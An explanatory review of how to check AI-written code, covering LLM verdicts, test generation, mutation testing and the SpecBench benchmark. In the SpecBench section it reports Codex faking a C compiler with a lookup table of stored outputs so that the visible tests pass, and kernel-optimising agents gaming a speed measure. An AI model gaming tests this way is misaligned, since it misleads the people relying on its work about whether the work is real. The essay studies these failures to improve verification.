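When the model wrongly rejected a program, it claimed a logic error in 48 per cent of its explanations, often without giving an input that would show it. Another 14 per cent relied on a requirement the model had made up, and 13 per cent on a boundary error that did not exist. Explanations were also unreliable when the verdict was right. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, it nearly always described the symptom correctly but named the right kind of bug only 59 per cent of the time, so a programmer who trusted the diagnosis could easily fix the wrong thing.

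Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. Jin and Chen count every reference solution as correct, but a loosely worded task can have several sensible readings. GPT-4o, Claude and Llama all rejected more correct programs on MBPP than on HumanEval, and MBPP's descriptions are much shorter. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 92 characters for a later version of MBPP and 451 for HumanEval.

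Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both the C study and this one, and made a different main error in each. On the C programs, it rejected 5 per cent of the sound ones and accepted 16 per cent of the faulty ones. On HumanEval, when asked only for a verdict, it rejected 26 per cent of the correct programs and accepted 2 per cent of the buggy ones. A model therefore has no fixed bias towards accepting or rejecting programs that a user could correct for. The prompts probably account for some of the difference. Bayer and colleagues defined each property exactly and told the model to pass any program that had it, whatever else was wrong with the code, which gave it little opportunity to reject sound programs over made-up requirements.

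### Reviewing one's own code

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports that models usually recognised security flaws in programs they had just written. Five models wrote 250 programs for security-sensitive tasks. Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a logical condition, found inputs that trigger a flaw in 90 of them. Each model then reviewed its own flawed programs for security vulnerabilities. One review timed out, and the models flagged 70 of the other 89 programs (78.7 per cent).

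A typical flaw occurs in code that reserves memory for $n$ integers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, $4n$ wraps around to 4 when $n = 2^{30}+1$, so the program reserves four bytes for about a billion integers. The proof that the code is flawed assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On a 64-bit machine the product normally fits, so a reviewer could have good reason to pass some of this code.

A larger problem is that every program in the review was vulnerable. A reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 89 out of 89, and Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its programs. Blain and Noiseux report no matching test on sound code, so the result measures the models' recall but not their false alarms. Suppose 36 of 100 programs are vulnerable and a reviewer flags 78.7 per cent of them. If it also flags 10 per cent of the sound programs, 82 per cent of its warnings are correct. If it flags 70 per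 cent of the sound ones, only 39 per cent are correct, barely better than the 36 per cent expected from picking programs at random. High false alarm rates do occur. GPT-4o, which flagged 12 of its 18 vulnerable programs here (67 per cent), rejected 58.5 per cent of correct HumanEval programs in Jin and Chen's study when it was required to give an explanation. A security review is a narrower task, so its false alarm rate may well be lower, but nobody can tell from these 89 programs.

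Blain and Noiseux, who founded the company behind the analysis tool they used, compare the 78.7 per cent with a 55.8 per cent rate of vulnerable code. That rate comes from a larger set of tasks and a partly different group of models. It also measures how often models write flaws, not how often they find them, so the difference between the two figures has no clear meaning. The original 50 tasks allow a better comparison. Telling the models to write secure code lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent, yet the same models flagged most of the proven flaws when asked to review them. This suggests that they knew more about these flaws than they applied while writing. The models may be better at checking than writing here, but showing this would require having them review sound programs with the same prompt.

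Models may also judge their own code too leniently. Higher scores for their own code don't prove this, because that code may really be better, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing the number of programs a judge accepts with the number that pass their tests. A judge is too generous if it accepts more programs than pass.

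*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) gives figures for how many of their own programs two models accepted, using a one-word answer, and how many passed the tests. Qwen3-Coder-30B accepted 72 per cent of its programs for BigCodeBench when only 40 per cent passed. On the competition problems of LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b accepted only 45 per cent when 80 per cent passed. On BigCodeBench, its acceptance rate of 43 per cent was close to the pass rate of 46 per cent, but its balanced accuracy was only 62 per cent, so it often accepted the wrong programs. gpt-oss-20b had to answer without its usual reasoning, which lowered its accuracy somewhat.

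Neither model judged the other's code, so these figures show whether a model is generous or harsh, but not whether it favours its own work. Gu and colleagues tested this and found that models were no worse at judging their own counterfeits than other models'. This result and the earlier evidence that apparent self-preference is largely a matter of style make it seem doubtful that models favour code because it is their own.

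An author's explanation of the code may influence the verdict more than the author's identity does. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes a test for this, in which one of two identical copies of the code carries a long self-justifying note. Coding agents often submit their work with such notes, so it is sensible to remove them before asking for a verdict.

### Signs of correctness inside the model

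A model's verdict on a program may not reflect everything the model has computed. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Ribeiro and colleagues looked for a pattern that marks correct code in the hidden states of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one wrong, and subtracted one program's hidden state from the other's. They then found the direction in which these differences varied most. A new program's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction.

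The test was to pick the correct program out of four. On BigCodeBench, choosing by the hidden-state score was right 50 to 56 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for choosing at random. Choosing by the models' stated confidence was right 25 to 41 per cent of the time, and choosing the program that the model was most likely to have written was right about 5 per cent of the time.

A result so far below chance suggests a problem with the test. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the three wrong ones came from language models, and other models tend to assign higher probability to such code. The hidden-state score may therefore have partly reflected where a program came from. Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is less open to this objection because it ranked several programs written by the same model. On HumanEval, choosing the top-ranked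 program gave a relative improvement of 21.3 per cent over the model's direct answer, compared with 17.7 per cent for an existing trained ranker. On BigCodeBench the improvement was 51 per cent, but picking a program at random already gave an improvement of 32.5 per cent.

Campos and colleagues used hidden states to predict whether a model's verdict was right. They measured the chance that a right verdict would score higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. For gpt-oss-20b on LiveCodeBench, the model's own confidence scored 0.57 and the hidden-state predictor scored 0.83. But the predictor trained on LiveCodeBench fell to 0.48 on BigCodeBench. Much of the signal came from recognising hard problems. When the researchers predicted program correctness in a new programming language and compared only programs for the same problem, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64.

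So models contain some information about a program's correctness that their answers leave out, at least on familiar kinds of task. For now, this information is most useful for deciding which verdicts to check with a real test. Even this use requires access to the model's internals and labelled examples from the same kind of task.

### Imagining a run and running the program

Some coding systems check a program by having the model that wrote it trace its execution step by step in text. *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) gives an example where this fails. A function should rotate a list to the right, turning [1, 2, 3] into [3, 1, 2]. Running the program immediately shows that it returns [2, 3, 1] instead, but the model's imagined trace ends with the expected output, and the model passes the program.

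Lee and Huang's own system runs the code. With GPT-4o it solved 77.0 per cent of 165 competition problems, but only 69.1 per cent when they replaced the real runs with imagined ones. The difference is about 13 problems, and they measured it with one model on one benchmark, so its exact size is uncertain. There is still a strong reason to expect a difference, because an interpreter executes each line as written, whatever its author meant.

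Running the program still leaves the oracle problem. When the right answer is unknown, the system prompts the model for properties that any right answer must have. Without these properties, the system could detect only crashes and solved 65.4 per cent of the problems, fewer than with imagined runs. The properties also have to rule out wrong answers. The faulty rotation's output, [2, 3, 1], has the same length and elements as the original list, so checking only those two properties would miss the error. Checking that the last element has moved to the front would catch it.

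Running code can also reveal when a model has wrongly rejected a program. Jin and Chen took each program that a model had rejected and ran it alongside the model's proposed fix. If both passed the tests and behaved alike, the fix was unnecessary, and they changed the verdict to "yes". This cut GPT-4o's false rejections on MBPP from 88.7 to 40.0 per cent and raised its false acceptances only from 0 to 0.4 per cent. However, the method relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, and a team with tests that good would have little need for the model's verdict. A team without them can still run both versions on many inputs and look at the cases where they differ.

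### How to use a verdict

Anyone who asks a model whether a program is correct should also ask for an input that the specification allows and the program fails on, the output the specification requires, the sentence that requires it, and the output the program will give. The user can then run the program on that input. If the program gives the required output, the model was mistaken about that fault, unless it is the kind that may not appear on every run, such as two threads interfering with each other. If the program gives a different output, a person still has to check that the quoted sentence requires what the model says it does, because models invent requirements. If the model offers no failing input, the user has learned only that it did not find one.

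A team needs to measure false alarms separately, on code known to be good. It can collect functions that have thorough tests and a long record of correct use, remove any comments vouching for them, and submit them with exactly the prompt it uses for new code. The share the model rejects estimates its false alarm rate for that prompt, and a new prompt or model needs a new measurement. A small sample can mislead, because a model that rejects none of 50 good functions could still have an underlying false alarm rate of almost 6 per cent.

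## Writing tests that can tell right from wrong code

A reviewer who finds a failing input by reading the code can save it as a test and use it to check every later version of the program. A collection of tests is called a *test suite*. A good suite has to run, contain the correct expected answers, and fail on wrong programs.

In the refund example, a test that calls a function the program doesn't have will not run. A test that expects a refund of 500 euros to need approval will run, but the correct program will fail it. Tests at 20 and 5,000 euros run and expect the right answers, but a program that wrongly sets the limit at 1,000 would also pass them. Running the suite on a program known to be correct exposes tests that cannot run or that expect the wrong answer. To find out whether the suite rejects wrong programs, a team needs a supply of wrong programs, which few teams have.

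### Coverage and planted errors

Many teams measure *coverage* instead, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Here is the faulty refund rule in Python:

```
def needs_approval(amount):
    if amount >= 500:
        return True
    return False
```

A test at 800 euros reaches the third line and a test at 300 reaches the fourth. Both tests pass, and together they execute every line and take both branches, so coverage is 100 per cent. The program still wrongly holds a refund of exactly 500 euros. Low coverage is a useful warning, because tests cannot find a bug in code they never run. High coverage means much less, because tests that called this function and ignored its answer would also reach 100 per cent.

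*Mutation testing* measures how well tests detect errors. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small error, and runs the tests on every copy. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Suppose the program has the correct rule, `amount > 500`, and handles only whole euros. Five mutants each make one change: `>` to `<`, `return True` to `return False`, `return False` to `return True`, `>` to `>=`, and 500 to 501. The tests at 300 and 800 kill the first three, for a score of 60 per cent. A test at 500 kills the `>=` mutant, and one at 501 kills the last. No test can kill a mutant that behaves exactly like the original, as `amount >= 501` does here.

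Mutation testing only makes sense if the original program is correct. Suppose the program uses `>=` where it should use `>`, so it wrongly approves at 500. A correct test at 500 would fail on the original program and be excluded, because the method requires a suite that passes on the original. A wrong test that expects approval at 500 would stay in the suite, and would even be counted as killing the mutant that fixes the bug.

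In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) checked how well coverage and mutation scores predict whether tests catch real bugs. They had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a faulty and a fixed version. When the models worked from correct code and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes, mutation scores and some kinds of coverage helped show which models wrote better tests. When the code might already contain the bug, as when a user checks an agent's new code, coverage was unreliable and mutation testing did not apply.

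### Writing tests compared with writing solutions

In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, write both solutions and tests for MBPP, a set of beginners' Python tasks. They ran the model's solutions against the benchmark's tests, and the model's tests against the benchmark's reference solutions. The model's solutions passed on 38.6 per cent of problems, but its tests passed on only 18.6 per cent.

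A set of tests was counted as correct only if every expected answer was right. When test cases were counted individually, the gap shrank to 44.2 against 37.6 per cent. It also shrank when the model reasoned before giving each expected answer and took the most common of several attempts, which raised the share of fully correct test sets to 31.4 per cent, though the solutions did not get the extra attempts. These figures measure only whether the expected answers are right, so a set of trivial tests could have scored perfectly.

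Even the improved tests were poor at identifying correct solutions. When Lin and colleagues sampled several solutions and used the tests to rank them, the pass rate was 35.0 per cent, compared with 38.6 per cent when the model submitted its first answer.

Sol-Ver trains one model to write both code and tests, using only the model's own output. The model first invents programming problems inspired by snippets of open-source code, which gave 103,280 problems after duplicates were removed. It then writes solutions, test inputs and expected outputs for each problem. The system keeps tests that cover many code branches and have varied expected outputs. If every expected output were "true", a function that always returns "true" would pass.

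The system then runs the solutions on the tests. If at least one solution passes them all, it treats both the solution and the tests as correct and trains the model to produce more like them. A second stage uses pairs to train the model to prefer a passing solution to a failing one, and the agreed expected answer to another of its candidate answers. The improved model then starts another round. The table shows the results after three rounds, in per cent.

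| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP: problems solved | 38.6 | 41.0 |
| MBPP: expected answers right | 42.7 | 51.8 |
| MBPP: wrong programs that pass the tests | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| LiveCodeBench: problems solved | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| LiveCodeBench: expected answers right | 20.1 | 41.5 |
| LiveCodeBench: wrong programs that pass the tests | 20.8 | 18.6 |

The model improved more at writing expected answers than at solving problems, which suggests that it had been trained on few examples of tests. The paper's headline gain of 17.49 per cent in test generation is the average relative fall in the rate at which wrong programs pass the tests, not a gain in accuracy. That rate is hard to interpret alone, because a test with a wrong expected answer rejects nearly every program, including correct ones. But accuracy also rose, so the tests did get better.

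Agreement between a solution and its tests is weak evidence that either is right, since the same model wrote both. In the first round, only 45 per cent of problems produced any agreement. Lin and colleagues doubled the training data by accepting partial agreement, but the model then solved only 36.0 per cent of MBPP problems, compared with 40.8 per cent when they required full agreement. The method did correct some errors. For a function that converts seconds to whole minutes, the model's expected answer for 3,781 seconds was 3 in the first round, 61 in the second and 63, the right answer, in the third.

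### Choosing among programs by self-written tests

Ranking programs by the number of tests they pass is risky when many of the tests are wrong. CodeT also considers how many programs behave alike. According to *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), the model writes up to several hundred tests, and the system runs every candidate program on all of them. It then groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score rises with the number of tests it passes and the number of programs in it, and the system submits a program from the highest-scoring group.

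Suppose a model writes six refund programs and five tests. Three tests are right, and the other two wrongly expect a 500-euro refund to wait for approval. Four programs are correct and pass three tests each. The other two contain the `>=` bug and pass all five, so choosing the program that passes the most tests would select a faulty one. Another method groups programs that pass the same tests and multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass. The correct group then wins 12 to 10, but with one more faulty program, the faulty group would win 15 to 12. This method therefore works when the model's mistakes are scattered but fails when it often repeats the same one.

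Choosing among a model's attempts with tests the model wrote itself helps on balance. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* used one such method, CodeT, in 58 combinations of model and benchmark, and the median gain over a single attempt was 7.3 percentage points. Better tests would help more. On BigCodeBench, a compressed 7-billion-parameter model solved 46.3 per cent of tasks in one attempt. Choosing among 50 attempts with its own tests raised this to 53.5 per cent, and choosing with some of the benchmark's tests raised it to 67.9 per cent. This comparison somewhat favours the benchmark's tests, because the held-out tests used for scoring came from the same suites. On the three other benchmarks, choosing with the model's own tests came within 1.3 to 4.3 points of choosing with the benchmarks' public tests.

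### Weak tests in benchmarks

Benchmark tests also pass some wrong programs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. There, 20 per cent of the solutions to medium problems and 40 per cent of those to hard ones failed. Published scores on hard problems can therefore be much too high. When companies use such tests as a training signal, a model can also learn to write wrong code that passes them.

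Ma and colleagues collected 1,840 competition problems, with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions each. They measured a test suite's *detection rate*, the share of wrong programs it rejects, and its *verifier accuracy*, the share of problems for which it rejects every known wrong program. When models wrote 50 complete tests per problem, many of the tests were invalid. The detection rate was often below 60 per cent, and verifier accuracy was below 10 per cent. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily but did much worse on the official tests.

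LiveCodeBench avoids wrong expected answers by having a model generate only the inputs and running a trusted solution to get the outputs. This still leaves the choice of inputs, and adding more random ones soon stops helping because they tend to catch the same errors. Let $p$ be the chance that one test catches a given wrong program, and $\rho$ the average correlation between tests. Then $n$ tests are worth only about

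$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and the detection rate is roughly $1-(1-p)^{n_{\text{eff}}}$. With $p=0.1$ and $\rho=0.05$, a hundred tests do the work of about 17 and catch 83 per cent of wrong programs. A thousand catch 87 per cent, and no number gets past 88. If the tests were independent, a hundred would catch practically everything.

Tests catch more wrong programs when their inputs target particular mistakes. Ma and colleagues' method, SAGA, gives a model several correct human solutions, along with wrong submissions paired with the same programmers' later corrections. The model looks for the differences and writes scripts that generate inputs to expose them. On problems from the competition site AtCoder, 50 of these tests caught about 94 per cent of wrong programs, compared with 83 per cent for 100 random ones. But SAGA's tests caught every known wrong program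 on only 41 per cent of the problems. The method also depends on a collection of past human mistakes, which a team building a new feature does not have.

### Whether writing tests helps an agent

An agent working on a real codebase can write tests as it goes and use them to correct its work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified to see whether agents that do this solve more issues. The agents worked through a simple command line, and their standard instructions recommended testing edge cases but did not say how. The table covers the first 3,000 runs, in which six models that led the benchmark in December 2025 each attempted 500 issues.

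| Model | Runs with new test files (%) | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6 | 63.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4 | 60.0 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and ranked near the top in issues solved, while the three models that wrote test files most often solved the fewest. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not show that tests are useless or harmful. GPT-5.2 could also check its work without creating a file, by running the project's existing tests or a short command. Agents ran their new tests an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on issues they solved, but hard issues naturally lead to more attempts.

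Changing the instructions for the same model gives a fairer comparison. Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi and DeepSeek to write none. GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues both before and after the change, while Gemini fell from 371 to 366, Kimi from 317 to 304, and DeepSeek from 300 to 291. None of these differences is statistically significant. Without new test files, Kimi read 49 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and DeepSeek 33 per cent fewer.

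The results are too uncertain to prove that the tests made no difference. Kimi's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and both models that had to stop writing test files solved fewer issues. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it gained 27 issues and lost 27 others. With one run per issue under each prompt, nobody can tell how many of those changes came from the tests rather than chance. Some of the paired runs also used different versions of the agent software.

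The agents largely used these files to see what the code did, and many were hardly tests in the usual sense. An assertion fails if a result differs from the expected value. A print statement only displays the result for the agent to interpret, so an agent that misunderstands the issue can accept a wrong value. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 prints and 5 assertions, and prints outnumbered assertions for all five models that wrote enough files to compare.

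The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that telling an agent to write tests will make it solve more issues. It provides little evidence about the effect of good tests, and it did not measure how useful tests are after the patch is finished, when they can catch mistakes in later changes.

### Tests in agents' pull requests

Developers who accept an agent's pull request may keep its tests for years. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents in open-source Java and Python projects. Of those that changed the program itself, 49.6 per cent also changed tests. The share has been rising, according to *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026). It also found that pull requests with tests were larger and took longer to complete than those without, but that developers merged both at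 similar rates.

A change without new tests may be safe if the project's existing tests already cover it. Dipongkor and colleagues measured this coverage for 1,877 merged pull requests whose projects they could build and run. Existing tests executed 61.5 per cent of the lines that agents had changed in Java, but only 27.0 per cent in Python. In 64.8 per cent of the Python pull requests, existing tests executed none of the changed lines.

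The agents' own tests usually did not increase coverage of the code the agents had changed. Where a pull request included test changes, these raised average coverage of the changed lines from 70.5 to 86.1 per cent in Java and from 24.8 to 34.5 per cent in Python. But only 35.9 per cent of the Java pull requests and 22.5 per cent of the Python ones showed any gain. Some of the Java changes already had full coverage. In Python, the tests that brought no gain usually ran other code. Error-handling code was especially poorly covered, and in Python 81 per cent of the changed lines in such blocks were not run by any test.

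Human developers might do no better in the same projects. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study in which tests written by AI and by people improved coverage by similar amounts. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) found that 27.7 per cent of agents' Python test files tried zero as an input, compared with 11.2 per cent of human ones. The agents' files also contained more signs of possible flakiness, such as random values. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. The comparison is rough because the researchers searched the files for patterns without running them, and the search could not recognise a common style of Python assertion.

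### Tests written from requirements alone

An agent that writes tests after the program can copy the program's behaviour into them. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces Req2Test-Bench, which prevents this by withholding the code that implements the behaviour. The agent gets a structured requirement, such as "given an order of 800 euros, when staff refund it, then the refund waits for a manager", along with the names of the functions to call and a copy of the project without that code. The evaluators then run the agent's test on the complete program and on mutants of it. A test is *kill-complete* if it passes on the complete program and kills every mutant that the developers' own test kills.

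The researchers ran eight combinations of agent and model on 2,051 requirements from eight projects. OpenAI's Codex agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the most passing tests, at 82.8 per cent of requirements, but was kill-complete on only 33.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Code agent with Claude Sonnet 5.5 did slightly better on the stricter measure, at 35.9 per cent.

A test that misses one mutant out of a hundred fails this measure. The passing tests from Codex with DeepSeek killed, on average, 91 per cent of the mutants that the developers' tests killed. With the threshold lowered to 95 per cent of those mutants, Codex with DeepSeek succeeded on 53.9 per cent of requirements, still well below its pass rate. The developers' test also reflects only one reading of the requirement, and a narrower test may be legitimate.

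Measuring code coverage would not have revealed most of the weak tests. Of this combination's passing tests that were not kill-complete, 77.9 per cent ran at least one planted error that the developers' test caught, but did not detect it.

Nearly all the weak tests fell short where the requirement left something unspecified. Sometimes the requirement didn't make clear how to set up the starting state. In one case, from a library for Word documents, the developers' test loaded a prepared document, while the agent's test built the object it needed directly. The agent's test therefore skipped the code that reads documents, and it killed only 10 mutants, while the developers' test killed 110. In other cases, the requirement listed a few fields of a response, but the developers expected the whole response to match.

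More expensive models did not solve this. With Codex, GPT-6 Sol cost 30 times as much per test as GPT-6 Luna, but its tests were kill-complete only three percentage points more often. Better instructions helped more. Adding a paragraph that told the agent to set up each situation through the project's own test files and helper functions raised the kill-complete share by 6 to 15 points on two of the projects. For 17 requirements with unstated expectations, a researcher spelled out what the developers' test checked, and the number of kill-complete tests rose from 2 to 14. A user would probably gain less, because the researcher had seen the developers' tests, but a user who knows what the feature is for can add the same kind of detail.

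### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

An agent that reads a faulty program before testing it may take the fault for the intended behaviour. In a companion study, *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) call a test "misguided" if it passes on the faulty version of a program and fails on the fixed one. In one of their examples, a Java method should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents, but the faulty version returned "false" for the same text, "abc", stored in two different kinds of object. A model that had seen this code wrote a test requiring the answer "false". Across 11 models, showing the faulty code instead of the fixed code produced more misguided tests and fewer that found the bug.

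The remedy was to have a model describe what the method should do, then write tests from that description with the code removed from the prompt. Adding the description did not help much when the faulty code stayed in the prompt. On correct code, the new procedure caused about as many false alarms as the old one, so a user can apply it without knowing whether the code has a bug.

To detect such tests, a user can start a fresh session and give a model the specification and the function's name and inputs, but not the code or the existing tests. The user then runs the new tests on the program and compares them with the agent's. If the agent's test expects a 500-euro refund to wait and the new one expects it to go through, the agent's test is wrong, because the specification says "above 500 euros". The second session can still misread the specification in the same way as the first, so for a few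 important boundaries it is worth writing down the expected answers by hand before looking at any output.

Fixing a bug can also expose misguided tests. After the fix, the user should run the old suite without letting the agent edit it. If a test that passed before now fails, either the fix introduced a new bug or the test expected the old bug's behavior, and the specification again shows which. An agent told only to make every test pass might put the bug back. The user should also run the new test for the fix on the old program, where it ought to fail. If it passes on both versions, it does not test the fix.

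## Testing whether the parts of a large system work together

The mix-up of euros and cents between the refund function and the payment service is typical of faults that only an integration test finds, because each part's own tests rely on unchecked assumptions about the other parts.

### Why sound parts fail together

Developers often test one part of a system by replacing the parts it depends on with *mocks*, stand-ins that return prepared answers. A mock keeps the test fast and repeatable, but it behaves the way its author believes the real part behaves. *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a component that writes XML, a common format for structured data. Code that uses the component must set an element's name before starting the element. If the code skips that step, the real component raises an error, but a mock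 accepts the calls in any order and the test passes.

Parts can also conflict without raising any error. In the shop, refunding an order and cancelling an unshipped order both pay the customer back. Each function is correct alone, but if an employee refunds an unshipped order and then cancels it, the shop will pay the customer twice unless both functions check the same record of payments.

The number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of features. A program with $n$ features has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of them, which is 45 pairs for 10 features, 190 for 20 and 780 for 40. If each pair independently has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault, the chance that every pair works is 64 per cent with 10 features, 15 per cent with 20 and 0.04 per cent with 40. These figures exaggerate the danger, because most features of a real program never interact and good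 design keeps them separate. Still, a team that writes a few tests per feature will cover a shrinking share of the ways its program can go wrong as the program grows.

### Thirty systems built from a specification

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how often coding agents build systems whose features work one at a time but not together. The benchmark has 30 tasks, from a reader for the data format JSON (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which exercises a single feature. It can run these tests as often as it likes. Held-out tests then combine the same features, as ordinary use would. The specification warns the agent that people will use the system this way, and a reference program for each task passes both sets of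 tests. The result of interest is the gap

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with the agents Codex, Claude Code, and OpenCode, which is open source and which they ran with several other models. A search program repeatedly prompted each agent for improvements and chose which version to develop further.

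Visible scores were close to 100 per cent almost everywhere, while held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two, which nine runs in ten stay below, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines. The fit was loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.21, where 1 would be an exact fit.

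Part of this trend may come from larger systems having fewer tests per line, and not from size itself. Tasks under 10,000 lines average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or one test for every 96 lines. Tasks over 25,000 lines average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, or one for every 844 lines. The rise might be much smaller for a team that adds tests in proportion to its code.

Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found that stronger models had smaller gaps. The visible scores hardly differed, so a team that switched to a weaker model would probably not notice a difference in its visible tests. Even strong models had gaps, and Claude Code's was 43 to 48 points under all three search methods. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports the opposite trend for a different kind of reward hacking, in which newer models gained more than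 older ones from access to known fixes.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. A search that keeps whichever version passes the most visible tests does not select for features that also work together.

### A database and two compilers

The most common failure in SpecBench appears in its SQL database task. In SQL, a language for querying databases, JOIN combines two tables, GROUP BY collects rows into groups, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. Agents often wrote separate code for each command. One database built this way passed 100 per cent of the visible tests but 35 per cent of the held-out ones. To list every department with more than ten employees, a query has to join the employee and department tables, group the result by department and filter the groups. The database failed on such queries because its grouping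 code could not find the columns that the join had added.

One task was to write a compiler for the C language, a program that translates C source code into instructions a machine can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard C compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The program it wrote looked up each test program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

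Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search program discarded it in favour of the table, a cheat Codex had also written, because the table scored higher. Any team that automatically keeps the version with the most passing tests is using the same selection rule.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, which has 186,000 lines of code, for a separate project. It tested the compiler against the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 C programs that developers use to find errors in compilers. Zhao and colleagues report that the compiler passes the whole suite. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8 per cent of the 46 visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the 299 held-out tests.

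Claude's compiler passed more than 97 per cent of the held-out tests that combined features in valid programs. Most of its failures were on the 61 invalid programs in the tests, which a compiler should reject. It silently accepted many of these, including one that passed three arguments to a function that takes two, one that declared the same variable twice, and one that assigned text to a number. Nothing in development had exposed the problem, because the torture suite checks that correct programs give correct results but does not check that incorrect programs cause errors.

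The 83.3 per cent pass rate also somewhat overstates how well the compiler handles unfamiliar tests, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the torture suite, which this compiler's developers had used all along. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about two thirds of the rest.

### Failing to build and failing to check

Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap". The name fits the stored-output compiler, but deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they inspected. Far more often, features failed to share information or the program mishandled unusual cases, and they write that the SQL database was not a case of deliberate cheating. Someone who reads only the name could easily conclude that agents cheat far more than they do.

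The gap also depends on which tests the evaluators chose. A C compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would fail 61 of the 299 held-out tests. Its gap would be 20 points, even though it had no trouble combining features. Some of the compilers that agents built had a gap of zero because they did not work at all and failed every test. It is safer to read the two scores separately.

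Someone deciding how far to trust an agent's checks needs to know why its held-out score is low. The agent may be unable to make the features work together, or it may be able to but not have noticed that they don't. One way to find out is to show the agent tests that combine features. If it then fixes the program, it had the skill to build it but had failed to check it. If the program still fails, at least part of the difficulty is in building.

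Zhao and colleagues ran this experiment by adding combination tests to the visible set and leaving the held-out set unchanged. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that most of it came from poor checking. According to the specification the agent was given, people would combine the features, so it could have written such tests itself. However, this task has only 11 held-out tests, so the 26-point drop amounts to about three tests.

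On the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the agent's difficulty satisfying more tests that made conflicting demands on closely connected code. Because the visible tests had also changed, the gap alone does not show how much worse the compilers became. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed. More visible tests therefore help most where the agent can already make the parts work together, and a SpecBench gap should not be attributed entirely to a failure of checking.

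Asking the agent to review its own work is a cheaper remedy, and Zhao and colleagues tried it in an earlier experiment published with SpecBench. Agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run one step of a calculation on a graphics chip. The agents could see how fast a kernel ran alone, while a hidden test measured the speed of training a whole model with it. Without any review, 78.5 per cent of the attempts made the kernel faster but brought no gain in the hidden test. When the model reviewed its history after each improvement for signs of exploiting the measure, that share fell to 59.1 per cent. On a second set of tasks, which included scheduling and packing problems, the same kind of review raised the share from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent.

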